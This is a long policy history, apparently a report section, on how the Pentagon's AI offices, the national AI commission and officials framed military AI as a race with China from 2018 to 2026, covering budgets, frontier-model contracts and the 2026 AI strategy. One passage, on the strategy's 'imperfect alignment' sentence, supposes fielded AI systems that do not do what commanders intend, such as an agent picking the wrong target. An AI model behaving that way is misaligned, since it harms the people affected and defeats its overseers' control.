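At a December 2018 hearing, published in the House Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications* (2019), a member of Congress raised the idea of an AI race and a Pentagon official partly corrected her. Representative Elise Stefanik, who chaired the subcommittee, said she was deeply concerned by headlines announcing America's looming defeat in "the global race for AI dominance" and asked whether the country was already behind. Lisa Porter, a senior official in the Pentagon's research office, replied, "Right now we are actually ahead." Porter credited decades of public investment in university research and a strong private sector, but agreed that the country could lose its lead.

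Shanahan's written testimony three months later did not use the words "arms race". Its passage on China and Russia repeated the strategy summary almost word for word, so he seems to have been using the department's standard language. He did worry about falling behind, and told reporters in 2019 that he did not want a future in which America's adversaries had a fully AI-enabled force and the United States did not.

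Since retiring in 2020, Shanahan has questioned the idea of a race more openly. He challenged the "AI arms race" narrative in a podcast interview with Kevin Frazier, according to *Scaling Laws* (2025), a notice from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Washington think tank where he is a fellow. Faggella's *Jack Shanahan* (2025) interviewed him about how to avoid an AI race while keeping America strong. He has also joined unofficial talks on AI between Americans and Chinese, which he discussed in CNAS's *Jack Shanahan* (2026).

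The positions of the Pentagon's first AI director are compatible. Someone can want the American military to adopt AI before the Chinese military does and still think "arms race" a poor description, particularly if the phrase makes officials hurry systems into use or give up on talks. A cynic could say that he became more relaxed about the race because he no longer had a budget to defend. His example is at least evidence that running such an office does not permanently commit a person to framing AI as a rivalry.

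Michael Groen, the Marine lieutenant general who took over JAIC in October 2020, argued that an industrial-age force could not expect to beat an information-age opponent. In April 2021 he and Robert Work, Maven's founder, held a Pentagon press briefing on the findings of the National Security Commission on AI, which Work had helped to lead. Like Shanahan, Groen argued for modernizing the armed forces. That gave JAIC a stake in military competition, but not in being first to build any particular frontier model.

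### The Commission's members and their ties

In section 1051 of the act that contained section 238, Congress established the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to consider how the United States should advance AI for its security and defense. Stefanik led the effort to create the commission. The leaders of six congressional committees chose twelve of the fifteen members, and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the other three. Schmidt became chairman and Work vice chairman.

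The Commission was formally independent but depended on the Pentagon for practical support. According to LittleSis, a database of ties among powerful people, the department helped with its staffing, offices and contracting. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, used freedom of information law to obtain a memo from the Department of Defense (2020) that moved $10 million of fiscal 2019 defense money to the Commission. JAIC served as the department's point of contact for the Commission, and Deasy told Congress that the center would benefit from the Commission's recommendations and help carry them out.

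Several commissioners worked for companies that could profit from more government spending on AI. Andy Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, Safra Catz ran Oracle, Eric Horvitz was a senior scientist at Microsoft and Andrew Moore led AI at Google's cloud division. While they served, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle were competing for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Schmidt owned a large amount of Alphabet stock and had invested in Rebellion Defense, a start-up that sold software to the military. Work sat on the board of the weapons maker Raytheon. Other members came from government and research, including Chris Darby, who ran the CIA-backed investment fund In-Q-Tel, and Jason Matheny, a former head of the intelligence agencies' research arm.

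Congress could hardly have found people who understood advanced AI without asking the companies building it. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, points out that private companies pay for most AI development, mainly for civilian uses, and that the Pentagon lags far behind them. But there was still a conflict of interest, because Schmidt had advised the Pentagon to create an AI center and now led the body that advised Congress on how much to spend on AI.

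### How the Commission argued for money

In 2019, the Commission wrote that developments in AI "cannot be separated from the emerging strategic competition with China". The Carnegie Endowment (2019), a foreign policy think tank, agreed but objected to treating the competition as an arms race. It distinguished leading in AI from winning, and argued that AI is a collection of methods for everything from recognizing objects to composing music, so it is unclear what a country would be racing toward or how anyone would know it had won.

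The Commission, which was created by Congress and funded from the defense budget, did not take that advice. Its final report of March 2021 fully adopted the framing of AI as a rivalry. The Commission opened the report by stating that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". It argued that China had the power, talent and ambition to become the world's AI leader within a decade, and that the United States had to win the competition. In a passage that GAO quoted, the Commission called AI technologies "the most powerful tools in generations" and predicted that they would bring enormous power to the companies and countries that used them.

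The Commission expected its full program to cost hundreds of billions of dollars over time. It wanted Congress to double civilian federal spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and it wanted the Pentagon to spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research by 2025. GAO reports that the Pentagon's fiscal 2022 request included $874 million for AI development, although that figure left out some AI spending. The Commission also wanted the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips.

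The claim that China would overtake the United States in AI within a decade gave Congress a deadline and a reason to put AI ahead of other good causes, which scientists' usual argument that more research would be useful does not. The claim had some basis, because China had announced in 2017 that it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030. The Commission added the conclusion that the United States had to win, and that large federal budgets were the way to do it.

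### What became law

Congress adopted some of the Commission's ideas before the final report appeared. In 2020 the Commission proposed that JAIC's director report to the secretary of defense. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2021 instead had the director report to the deputy secretary for two years, and it let the center award up to $75 million in contracts under its own authority through fiscal 2025. JAIC, which was the Pentagon's liaison to the Commission, thus gained rank and some independence with the Commission's help. The same act created a task force to plan a shared pool of computing power and data for AI researchers, another idea the Commission had promoted.

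The largest related sum came in 2022, when the CHIPS and Science Act provided about $52 billion for the American semiconductor industry. The Commission had called for such subsidies, but chip companies and senators from both parties had too, and a bill was already before Congress in 2020. The Commission probably strengthened a campaign that would have existed without it. Congress did not create the White House technology council or the national digital academy that the Commission wanted, and civilian research spending did not double each year.

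Smaller sums followed for the military. The fiscal 2022 spending law included $200 million to help combatant commands use AI and $50 million to recruit and train AI specialists, according to C4ISRNET's *Congress wants new $200 million program to strengthen AI at combatant commands*. Officials again described AI as an edge over Russia and China. In July 2021, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had promised JAIC $1.5 billion over five years at a conference held by the Commission. According to Potomac Officers Club's *Defense Secretary Says JAIC to Get $1.5B in Next Five Years*, this would raise the center's annual funding from about $200 million to $300 million. By GAO's figures, the center already had $278.2 million, so the promised increase was smaller than it sounded.

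The Commission probably did more than any other body in this period to carry the framing of AI as a contest with China from the defense world into legislation. Stefanik's remarks in 2018 show that some legislators held this view before the Commission's members had written anything. The Commission gave legislators a detailed program and, in some cases, wording they could put straight into a bill.

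### What it proposed on talks with rivals

The Commission supported some diplomacy alongside competition. Its final report proposed that American officials use existing security talks with Russia and China to discuss how AI might make a crisis more dangerous. The report also recommended that the United States state publicly that only a human could authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same commitment from both countries.

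The Commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, arguing that nobody could yet verify one and that Russia and China would probably not comply. These proposals all concerned weapons and crises. The report appeared twenty months before ChatGPT, and the Commission did not propose joint limits on developing highly capable AI, because it was not mainly worried about losing control of such systems.

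### Chaillan's claim that China had already won

Nicolas Chaillan, who resigned in September 2021 as the Air Force's first chief software officer, went further than the Commission. That October he told the *Financial Times* that the United States had no fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years and that, in his opinion, the contest was "already over". He blamed slow bureaucracy, weak cyber defenses, long debates about AI ethics and Google's reluctance to work with the Pentagon. He said Chinese companies had to work with their government.

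An Air Force spokesperson responded mildly, saying that Secretary Frank Kendall had discussed Chaillan's recommendations with him and thanked him for his work. Robert Spalding, a retired Air Force general who had been a defense attaché in Beijing, thought the complaints were justified. Chaillan then clarified that he had not meant the United States had already lost, only that it would have no chance in 15 years if it did not wake up. This was much closer to the Commission's view that China could overtake the United States within a decade.

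Chaillan knew the Pentagon's software well but had no special knowledge of China's. His interview is therefore good evidence that the department adopted technology slowly, but poor evidence of which country was ahead. It also shows that a critic of the Pentagon could cite China to support an argument as readily as its budget officials did. Chaillan later founded Ask Sage, a company that sells generative AI tools to government agencies.

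Despite these warnings, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of the CDAO in December 2021, and it absorbed JAIC the following year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why DoD's New Approach to Data and Artificial Intelligence Should Enhance National* credits JAIC with putting AI on the Pentagon's agenda, but judges that it arguably focused too little on policy to lead on policy and had too little technical strength to lead on algorithms. JAIC also lacked the authority to make the armed services adopt AI. In fiscal 2021, three years after Patrick Shanahan told JAIC to coordinate the department's AI work, the data company Govini counted fifteen separate Pentagon organizations paying for AI and related technology, often without formal coordination.

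## The Chief Digital and AI Office and its frontier-model contracts, 2022 to 2025

The Pentagon tried to fix its scattered AI work with a merger. On December 8, 2021, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, whose office is also known as the CDAO. It combined four organizations:

- the Joint AI Center, which it replaced
- the Defense Digital Service, a team of software experts with commercial experience who took on urgent technical problems
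- the Chief Data Officer, whose job was to make the department's data usable across its many branches
- Advana, a data and analytics platform that belonged to the department's comptroller, or chief financial officer

Hicks gave mostly administrative reasons. She wrote that the department needed "stronger alignment and synchronization" to help commanders decide faster. An official who briefed reporters anonymously said more bluntly that the department had set up its AI, data and digital offices so that each operated "as if the others don't exist", which left some work duplicated and some undone (Federal News Network, 2021).

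Hicks did not mention China in that order or in the longer memo that followed, the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022). In the memo she wrote only that the department had to work at the speed and scale "necessary to preserve military advantage". But when the Pentagon announced the merger, a senior official told reporters that the new office would aim to meet the "pacing threat of China", Inside Defense reported. The Pentagon uses "pacing threat" for the rival against which it measures its own forces. In June 2022 a Pentagon news item carried by the 960th Cyberspace Wing introduced the office's first permanent chief, the technology executive Craig Martell, three days into the job. It opened with the need to keep a battlefield advantage while China and Russia developed their own military AI.

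### The authority that came with rank

The office opened on February 1, 2022, with John Sherman as acting chief, and became fully operational on June 1. Its chief reported directly to Hicks. Congress had already given the Joint AI Center's director that access, but only for two years. Hicks later said she wanted an "empowered" chief, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The new rank let the chief demand access to any of the department's data, use special hiring rules, and sign contracts under the authority Congress had given the Joint AI Center. The chief could also ask other officials to waive Pentagon rules that slowed digital projects, and those officials had to answer by a deadline.

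After the merger, the law still required the Chief Data Officer to report through the chief information officer, so Hicks told the new office to draft legislation to change that. The Defense Digital Service, which had prized its direct line to the secretary of defense, now had a supervisor in between. In the Department of Defense's *Memorandum on Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer*, Hicks left personnel programs with the department's personnel chief and made the CDAO responsible for getting Advana through its audits.

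The office reached its highest formal rank in November 2024, when Hicks approved a permanent charter, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 5105.89, Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024). Under the charter, the chief reported directly to the secretary of defense and could issue policy for the whole department, although the Congressional Research Service describes the chief as reporting to the deputy secretary until August 2025. The charter gives the office's purpose as using data and AI "to generate competitive advantage" but doesn't name a competitor.

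### What the budget bought

The Department of Defense's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2024), the Pentagon's annual list of research and development requests, includes the office's main research budget and a smaller line, mostly for work on responsible AI. HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities*, an entry in a commercial database of government spending, gives later figures for the smaller line.

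| Fiscal year | Main research line | Responsible-AI line |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $274.9 million (actual) | $12.4 million (actual) |
| 2024 | $615.2 million (request) | $13.0 million (actual) |
| 2025 | $371.8 million (request) | $9.3 million (enacted) |
| 2026 | $380.9 million (2024 forecast) | $0 (request) |

These lines leave out the office's operating funds and a separate line for military intelligence work, so they understate its budget. The large 2024 figure is only a request, because Congress had not passed a full-year appropriation when the Pentagon published the list.

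The main line began at almost the same level as the Joint AI Center's entire 2021 budget of $278.2 million. C4ISRNET (2024) reported that the Pentagon wanted $1.8 billion for all its AI work in 2025, and the main line's request was about a fifth of that. Most AI money therefore went to other parts of the department. Officials also expected little growth in the office, forecasting between $379 million and $393 million a year for the main line through 2029, according to HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO)*.

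HigherGov also describes what the main line paid for, which was mostly groundwork. The office ran Advana for a growing number of users and maintained a secure platform where outside partners could develop AI. It wrote methods for testing AI systems, cleaned up logistics and personnel data, and taught senior leaders about AI. The Defense Digital Service ran bug bounties, which pay outside hackers to report security flaws. The Pentagon would need most of these things even if China had no AI program, just as it would have needed the Joint AI Center's maintenance software.

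The responsible-AI line had more to do with frontier models. It paid for guidance on using AI safely and supported a red-teaming program, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The Pentagon requested nothing for this line in fiscal 2026 because it was moving the work and its funding elsewhere in the budget.

### Task Force Lima and the turn to commercial models

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than six months after the office reached full operation. In August 2023 Hicks set up Task Force Lima inside the CDAO to study generative AI (systems that produce text, images or computer code), especially the large language models behind chatbots. The CDAO presented the task force as a way to learn how to use these tools "in a responsible manner". Its leader also said the department had to consider "the extent to which our adversaries will employ this technology". He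 named no country in that remark, but *Pentagon creates generative AI task force*, Wang's article in the *South China Morning Post*, quoted it in the context of "fierce competition with China".

The task force spent about a year examining hundreds of tasks that AI might help with, from battlefield decisions to health records and financial management. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) reports many possible uses but also serious technical problems. The models made things up, nobody could fully explain their answers, attackers could exploit them, and the Pentagon had few good ways to test them. The task force advised leaders to use generative AI only for tasks it was well suited to.

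It also found that even the most advanced trials were short of computing power, and that many depended on a few leaders with unusual technical knowledge. Buying rules written for hardware did not suit software that changes constantly. Employees might paste sensitive information into public chatbots, so the task force wanted the department to expand its own secure tools, such as NIPRGPT and CamoGPT.

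The task force's most important recommendation for the office's future was that the department use commercial models and talent, and do its own research only where commercial products could not handle a military task. The task force also wanted to ensure that the Pentagon could license frontier models.

This was sensible advice, since companies were already far ahead and the Pentagon was short of computing power even to run their models. But it made the office depend on a handful of companies to keep improving frontier models and selling them to the military, whereas officials can commission and own software that predicts when a helicopter part will fail. The task force reached this position without citing a foreign threat, and the summary refers several times to American "advantage" without specifying over whom.

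### A $100 million start

On December 11, 2024, the office closed Task Force Lima and replaced it with an AI Rapid Capabilities Cell. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon launches new generative AI ‘cell’ with $100M for pilots, experiments* (2024) explains how the cell planned to spend its first $100 million. Small companies would get $40 million in grants, for which about 400 had applied. Four trials of frontier models, two to help frontline forces and two to speed up office work, would cost $35 million. Another $20 million would pay for test environments run by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and $5 million would let combatant commands try new tools in exercises. The money came from research funds in the 2024 and 2025 budgets.

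Radha Plumb, Martell's successor, said in AFCEA's *DoD Folds Task Force Lima Into a More Permanent AI Cell* that the cell would try a tool quickly, check whether it worked and whether people used it, and then buy it for more of the department if the results justified that.

Plumb was much more specific about rivals than Hicks was in the founding orders. She named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as adversaries that were adopting AI faster and faster, and called this a significant risk to national security. But she had just said that the United States, and especially its private sector, was "at the cutting edge" of AI, according to the Pentagon's report of the announcement, carried by the 315th Airlift Wing. Plumb was therefore worried about how quickly other militaries would put AI to use, rather than about another country building the most capable model first. Iran and North Korea were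 not serious contenders to build such a model.

Plumb had a reason to stress the threat that day, because she was due to leave with the Biden administration the next month and the new administration could easily have canceled a cell that was a few weeks old. But she said she expected the work to continue because it had support from both parties in Congress and from the incoming team. Some of Donald Trump's advisers already wanted a push on AI modeled on the Manhattan Project, so she hardly needed to persuade them that AI was urgent.

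### Four agreements with frontier companies

On July 14, 2025, the CDAO (2025) announced that it had awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies would help the department develop "agentic" workflows, in which an AI system carries out a series of steps toward a goal instead of answering one question at a time. The office wanted to use these workflows in combat, intelligence and administration.

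As with Palantir's Maven contract, each ceiling limits what the government may order. The Pentagon owes money only for the work it orders, which could total far less than the ceiling. The four ceilings add up to $800 million, more than twice the 2025 request for the office's main research line, so the office could not have paid that much from that line in a single year. The July 14 announcement did not give the sum committed to any of the four companies.

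Doug Matty, then the office's chief, said AI was helping the military "maintain strategic advantage over our adversaries". He did not name the adversaries. The announcement also credited the companies with studying the risks and benefits of frontier AI, but it did not describe the risks.

The office signed the contracts under its own authority, which it had inherited from the Joint AI Center, and said this proved that the Pentagon could buy "at the speed of emerging technology". Officials stressed the pace of the technology more than that of a rival.

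Many Pentagon employees could already use commercial models. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the CDAO had worked with the Army to offer several of them through a shared workspace, which ran on software from Nicolas Chaillan's company, Ask Sage. The office had also built models into Advana and Maven Smart System. Before the end of 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives military, civilian and contract staff access to generative AI, according to the CDAO.

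By then the office, which had begun with databases and image recognition, needed frontier models for much of its most visible work. This gave it a larger stake in frontier AI than Project Maven or the Joint AI Center had at the start. It benefited whenever American companies improved their models, and it would have struggled if the best models had come from China, since the Pentagon could hardly run its operations on them. But it did not need any company to reach superintelligence first. Reliable access to good models mattered more, and the office could lose that access without any action by China. In 2026, for example, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use the company's model Claude, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported.

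The agreements may also have affected how other countries saw the contest. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites them as a sign that the government wants to buy AI for military use from companies that remain independent of it. The paper warns that rival governments may overestimate how close these ties are. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as a sign of American state power. Contracts with four leading companies could make close ties seem more plausible, even if the Pentagon spends little under them. This is a reason to expect a Chinese reaction, but the paper does not report that these awards caused one.

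### Departures and a lower rank

While the office was signing these agreements, its leaders kept leaving. Martell resigned in early 2024 and Plumb left in January 2025. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that questions about the office's future and its next leader followed, until Matty took over in April. According to MeriTalk, Matty stayed until December, when Andrew Mapes became acting chief, and Cameron Stanley, who had once led Project Maven, came next. Stanley was the fourth permanent chief in less than four years.

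In DefenseScoop's *DOD’s AI hub assembles new budget and programming cell*, a Pentagon spokesperson described a new team that would examine the office's processes and "pain points" and check that its spending matched the department's priorities. A federal watchdog had recently raised concerns that the office's budget overlapped with the chief information officer's, the kind of duplication the merger was supposed to end.

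After Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration looked for savings across the government, and many of the CDAO's senior leaders and technical staff left. The office also closed its chief technology officer's directorate, which had received more than $340 million in fiscal 2024. Officials wrote in budget documents that the directorate "no longer exists or manages resources", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of ‘efficiencies’*. An official said the closure would have "minimal mission impact" because the other directorates each had their own technical staff, but would not say where the directorate's people and money had gone. The office was losing technical staff just as it was taking on more complicated products from outside companies, and it needed such staff to judge whether those products worked.

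The office then stopped reporting directly to the deputy secretary. In a memo of August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that moving the office to the under secretary for research and engineering would bring AI strategy, development and use under one official and settle long-term responsibility for the department's main AI platforms and their funding. The Congressional Research Service saw the change as a demotion, but a defense official told MeriTalk that it would create "a powerful innovation engine that can deliver AI superiority from laboratory to battlefield" and would not add layers of review.

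The Pentagon remained interested in AI despite the demotion. Its fiscal 2026 budget request included its first dedicated line for autonomy and AI systems, worth $13.4 billion. Most of that was for drones, other uncrewed vehicles and the software to support them, and only $200 million was specifically for AI and automation. A central AI office can therefore lose standing while AI spending rises, if the money goes to the people who buy weapons.

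### Whether weakness led officials to invoke a rival

A weak office has some reason to talk about a dangerous rival, because its leaders must keep persuading others that their work matters. But a chief who has just lost access to the deputy secretary has a smaller audience for such warnings, and may do better by promising savings or repeating a new superior's priorities.

There is little evidence in the public record that the office talked more about China as it grew weaker. A senior official invoked China at the founding, when the office was about to gain rank. Plumb listed four adversaries three weeks after Hicks approved the charter that gave the office its highest formal standing, although Plumb was about to leave. In July 2025, after months of departures, Matty mentioned only "our adversaries". The official who defended the August move promised superiority but, in the remarks MeriTalk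 quoted, did not say over which country.

In December 2025, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had taken charge of the office, was spending part of every Tuesday recruiting people for the CDAO and the rest of his organization. In remarks that month, he contrasted the crude bombs of the war on terror with "very sophisticated adversaries in China" and the fighting in Ukraine, according to an article on a George Washington University website. He was making an ordinary military point, that the Pentagon needs different weapons against a modern army than against insurgents. Insecurity is a poor explanation for his remarks, because his authority had just grown.

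Whether officials mentioned adversaries seems to have depended more on the occasion than on the office's strength. Hicks wrote the founding memos and the charter to divide responsibilities among officials, which did not require naming an enemy. Officials speaking to reporters had to explain why the public should care, and they mentioned China or unnamed adversaries under both Biden and Trump, whether the office was gaining or losing strength.

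## The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy and the Super Intelligence Office

When Kathleen Hicks set up the CDAO, she wrote of preserving a military advantage. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used stronger language in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a six-page memo issued on January 9, 2026. He wrote that "Military AI is going to be a race for the foreseeable future" and used the word "race" five times in all, once in the phrase "AI arms race". The department issued two related memos the same day. On January 12, Hegseth gave a speech to promote what *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors from the law firm Holland & Knight, calls an "AI-first" agenda.

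### A race without a named opponent

Hegseth did not mention China in the memo. He wrote of "adversaries" twice and "the enemy" once, although a classified annex, which he sent separately, may be more specific. Hegseth and Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the CDAO, both compared the Pentagon with American technology companies at least as much as with China. Hegseth wrote that the United States already led its adversaries in putting AI to military use, and that the rapid progress of American companies was fueling the race. Michael promised to "match the velocity of America's AI industry", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

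Hegseth was writing about a race to use AI. He did not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence, and he expected private companies to develop the frontier models that the military would adopt. But he tied the strategy to wider national goals by opening with an executive order in which President Trump called for American AI dominance for the sake of both the economy and security. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from INSS at the National Defense University, interprets this as a deliberate merger of military modernization, economic competition and geopolitics.

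Hegseth spoke only of "any adversary" when he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "we absolutely have to stay ahead", according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. Cameron Stanley, the CDAO's chief, was more specific, telling a House subcommittee on May 14 that the strategy supported several defense goals, including deterring China (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*).

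Stanley cited China again to explain why the Pentagon needed more computing power. He said experts estimated that the Chinese state had invested $150 billion to $300 billion in energy and computing for AI in recent decades, compared with tens of billions in coordinated US federal investment. Earlier in the same statement, however, he had put American private spending on AI infrastructure at more than $400 billion in 2025 alone. By these figures, China is far ahead in government spending, but the United States would probably lead if private spending were included.

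Five days later Elissa Slotkin, the senior Democrat on a Senate subcommittee, went further than any of these officials. She compared AI to the nuclear race and said that "who gets to the most capable AI first does really matter", according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026). She understood China to be six to twelve months behind. Michael, who testified next, spoke of "our adversaries" and of getting technology to the battlefield.

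In this exchange Slotkin, the legislator, was the one who treated frontier AI as a race. But she also mentioned a recent classified briefing on the AI race with China. Defense or intelligence officials probably gave that briefing, and if so, they may have shaped her view in a way outsiders cannot check.

### What Hegseth may have meant by "alignment"

Hegseth also told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...". He did not define "alignment", and the sentence means very different things depending on the definition.

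AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. CNAS (2026) took Hegseth to be using the word in this sense, and argued that alignment would only become more important even if the military was right to accept more risk. On this reading, Hegseth was telling the armed forces to use systems that may not do what their commanders want. The result could be a clumsy summary of a document or an AI agent that picks the wrong target.

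Pentagon officials more often use "alignment" to mean that offices, plans and policies fit together. Hicks asked for "stronger alignment" when she created the CDAO. Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Joint AI Center, used the word the same way about Hegseth's reorganization of the department's technology offices that January. "I like the alignment rationale," he told Breaking Defense, though he predicted friction. In the memo, Hegseth used "aligned" and "aligns" only for agreement with policy. He may have meant that officials should not wait for everyone to agree.

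He could also have meant the fit between a product and a military need, so that troops would take a useful tool now and improve it later. The rest of the paragraph is about how fast units learn and adopt new tools, which suits this reading and the organizational one better than the technical one. But "the risks of imperfect alignment" sounds much like AI safety language, and the people carrying out the memo deal every week with companies that use "alignment" in its technical sense.

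The ambiguity matters because an official who wants to skip a test of how a model behaves can cite the sentence, whatever Hegseth meant by it. Two paragraphs later, he listed "test and evaluation" among the processes in which the department had to eliminate "blockers". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, note that Congress had just told the Pentagon, when writing security rules for AI contractors, to weigh how much the rules would slow AI down against how much they would reduce security risks. Hegseth's sentence suggests that the department will favor speed.

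Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* argues that the Pentagon now measures success by how fast it adopts technology instead of by reliability or performance. That is a little too strong, since Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact", which could show whether a tool works, though he did not ask for any measure of how often it fails.

### Turning a race into office rules

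Hegseth chose seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with a single leader and a partner organization. Every project had to give its future users a first demonstration within six months. Its leader had to report monthly to Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg and to Michael, mainly on how quickly the project was putting tools into use. Each service, command and agency had 30 days to choose at least three projects of its own to follow the same pattern.

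In May, Stanley told the House that the CDAO had launched all seven. His statement and the CDAO's *Organization* page provide most of the detail about them.

| Project | Aim | Progress that officials have described |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Have elite units and technology companies try new ways of fighting with and against AI | With Special Operations Command, took new drones from development to trained operators in 90 days |
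| Agent Network | Use AI agents in battle, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike | Under way with Indo-Pacific Command, with the first targeting agents due within a year |
| Ender's Foundry | Simulate combat against adversaries that use AI | Draws on data from live exercises |
| Open Arsenal | Turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years" | Is removing barriers between military and intelligence data |
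| Project Grant | Replace fixed ways of deterring an enemy with "dynamic pressure" | Indo-Pacific Command is a co-leader |
| GenAI.mil | Give three million staff access to leading AI models | More than 1.2 million users by mid-May |
| Enterprise Agents | Work out how to build AI agents for office work quickly and securely | Launched by mid-May |

Hegseth applied several other rules to the whole department:

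- The CDAO must arrange for vendors' newest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and buyers must treat this as a main criterion when choosing a model.
- Michael must set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not written into law.
- The Pentagon's director of cost assessment will review the funding of exercises and experiments that do not make meaningful use of AI.
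- Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use", a term at the center of the later dispute with Anthropic.

Only some of these rules gave the CDAO new power. Its biggest gain came from the part of the memo on data. Since 2022 its chief had been able to demand access to the department's data. Hegseth now let the office order the release of any data to cleared users with a valid purpose, and gave officials who refused seven days to justify their refusal to Michael. He also told the CDAO to rank AI projects across the department by speed and impact, and to define the measures of use and usefulness that, he wrote, would mainly determine future funding.

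Michael gained more authority than the CDAO did. He controlled the board that could waive rules, he heard disputes over data, and the CDAO still reported to him. By May 2026 he also oversaw the Defense Innovation Unit and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Michael Groen, Shanahan's successor at the Joint AI Center, told Breaking Defense that he would celebrate the day when officials "stop writing org charts and start writing code".

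The rules give people in these offices a reason to hurry that has little to do with China. If funding depends on use and speed, a project leader benefits from releasing a tool quickly whether or not the Chinese army is doing the same, and the monthly reports would continue even if relations with China improved.

### Results so far

GenAI.mil has produced the most visible results. The site opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini models. James Mazol, Michael's deputy, said in September 2026 that about 80,000 people in the department had been using generative AI when Trump returned to office, and that 1.7 million had used GenAI.mil. About half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*).

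Officials' user figures are hard to reconcile. In *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, Kelley (2026) had reported nearly the same total as Mazol in early July, so either growth had stalled or Mazol was using an old number. The same week that Mazol spoke, Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* a weekly count higher than Mazol's total since the site's launch. The site is clearly popular, but the CDAO both runs it and defines the department's measures of success, so outsiders would need to know what counts as a user to interpret these figures.

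Much of what employees do on the site is routine, such as filling out travel forms, handling long documents and looking up federal law. Stanley told the House that its users had more than 60,000 AI agents in use, some of which give guidance on the law of armed conflict. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes a team that helps units such as the 82nd Airborne Division use AI to simplify their work.

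The 30-day rule has been harder to meet. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on February 9 that ChatGPT would join the site, but employees could not use it until August 31, when xAI's Grok also became available. Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) reports that officials had also promised Anthropic's Claude, but the company's dispute with the Pentagon ended that plan.

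The delay of almost seven months does not strictly break the rule, because adding a new supplier to a secure network takes more work than updating a model already on it. But it does suggest that security approvals and contracts set the pace more than Hegseth's deadline did, although the official who explained the launch to Vincent said the department was "moving at wartime speed".

The seven projects had until about July 9 to give their first demonstrations. Swarm Forge appears to have met the deadline, if the CDAO's account of trained operators having drones is accurate, but the office published no test results with that account. Agent Network's schedule allowed a year for the first targeting agents, so any demonstration within six months would have covered earlier work. The other projects are harder to judge. In his May statement, Stanley described the purpose of several and offered to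 brief members of Congress on the details.

By September Stanley was worried about having too much AI for the available computers. "AI is getting put into everything. That scares me," he said at the conference where Mazol gave his figures. He wanted the department to choose models of the right size for each task, which would cost less to run. This is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's demand for the "latest and greatest" models at every level, and it shows how the daily problems of running an AI service can lead an office to think less about a race.

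Stanley did not favor slowing AI development, though. Graham reports that he responded to calls for a slowdown by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". His position on frontier AI was clearer than the ones Radha Plumb and Doug Matty had taken when they announced the CDAO's work with the leading companies. His argument assumes that a rival would continue if the United States stopped. This is a serious objection to an American pause, but not to a proposal for both countries to slow down together.

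### Congress assigns the Pentagon a task on AGI

The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, enacted on December 18, 2025, required the secretary of defense to create a committee on advanced AI by April 1, 2026. Hegseth issued his memo three weeks after the act became law and did not mention this task in it. The provision's text appears in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The provision is the clearest case of Congress giving the department a formal task on AGI, although Lawfare notes that the act does not define the term.

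The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead the committee. The CDAO's chief is one of thirteen officials the act places on it by title, and has no special role. The members must write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including AGI. They must also forecast which technologies could produce AGI, from frontier models to new kinds of chips, and analyze how such systems would affect commanders.

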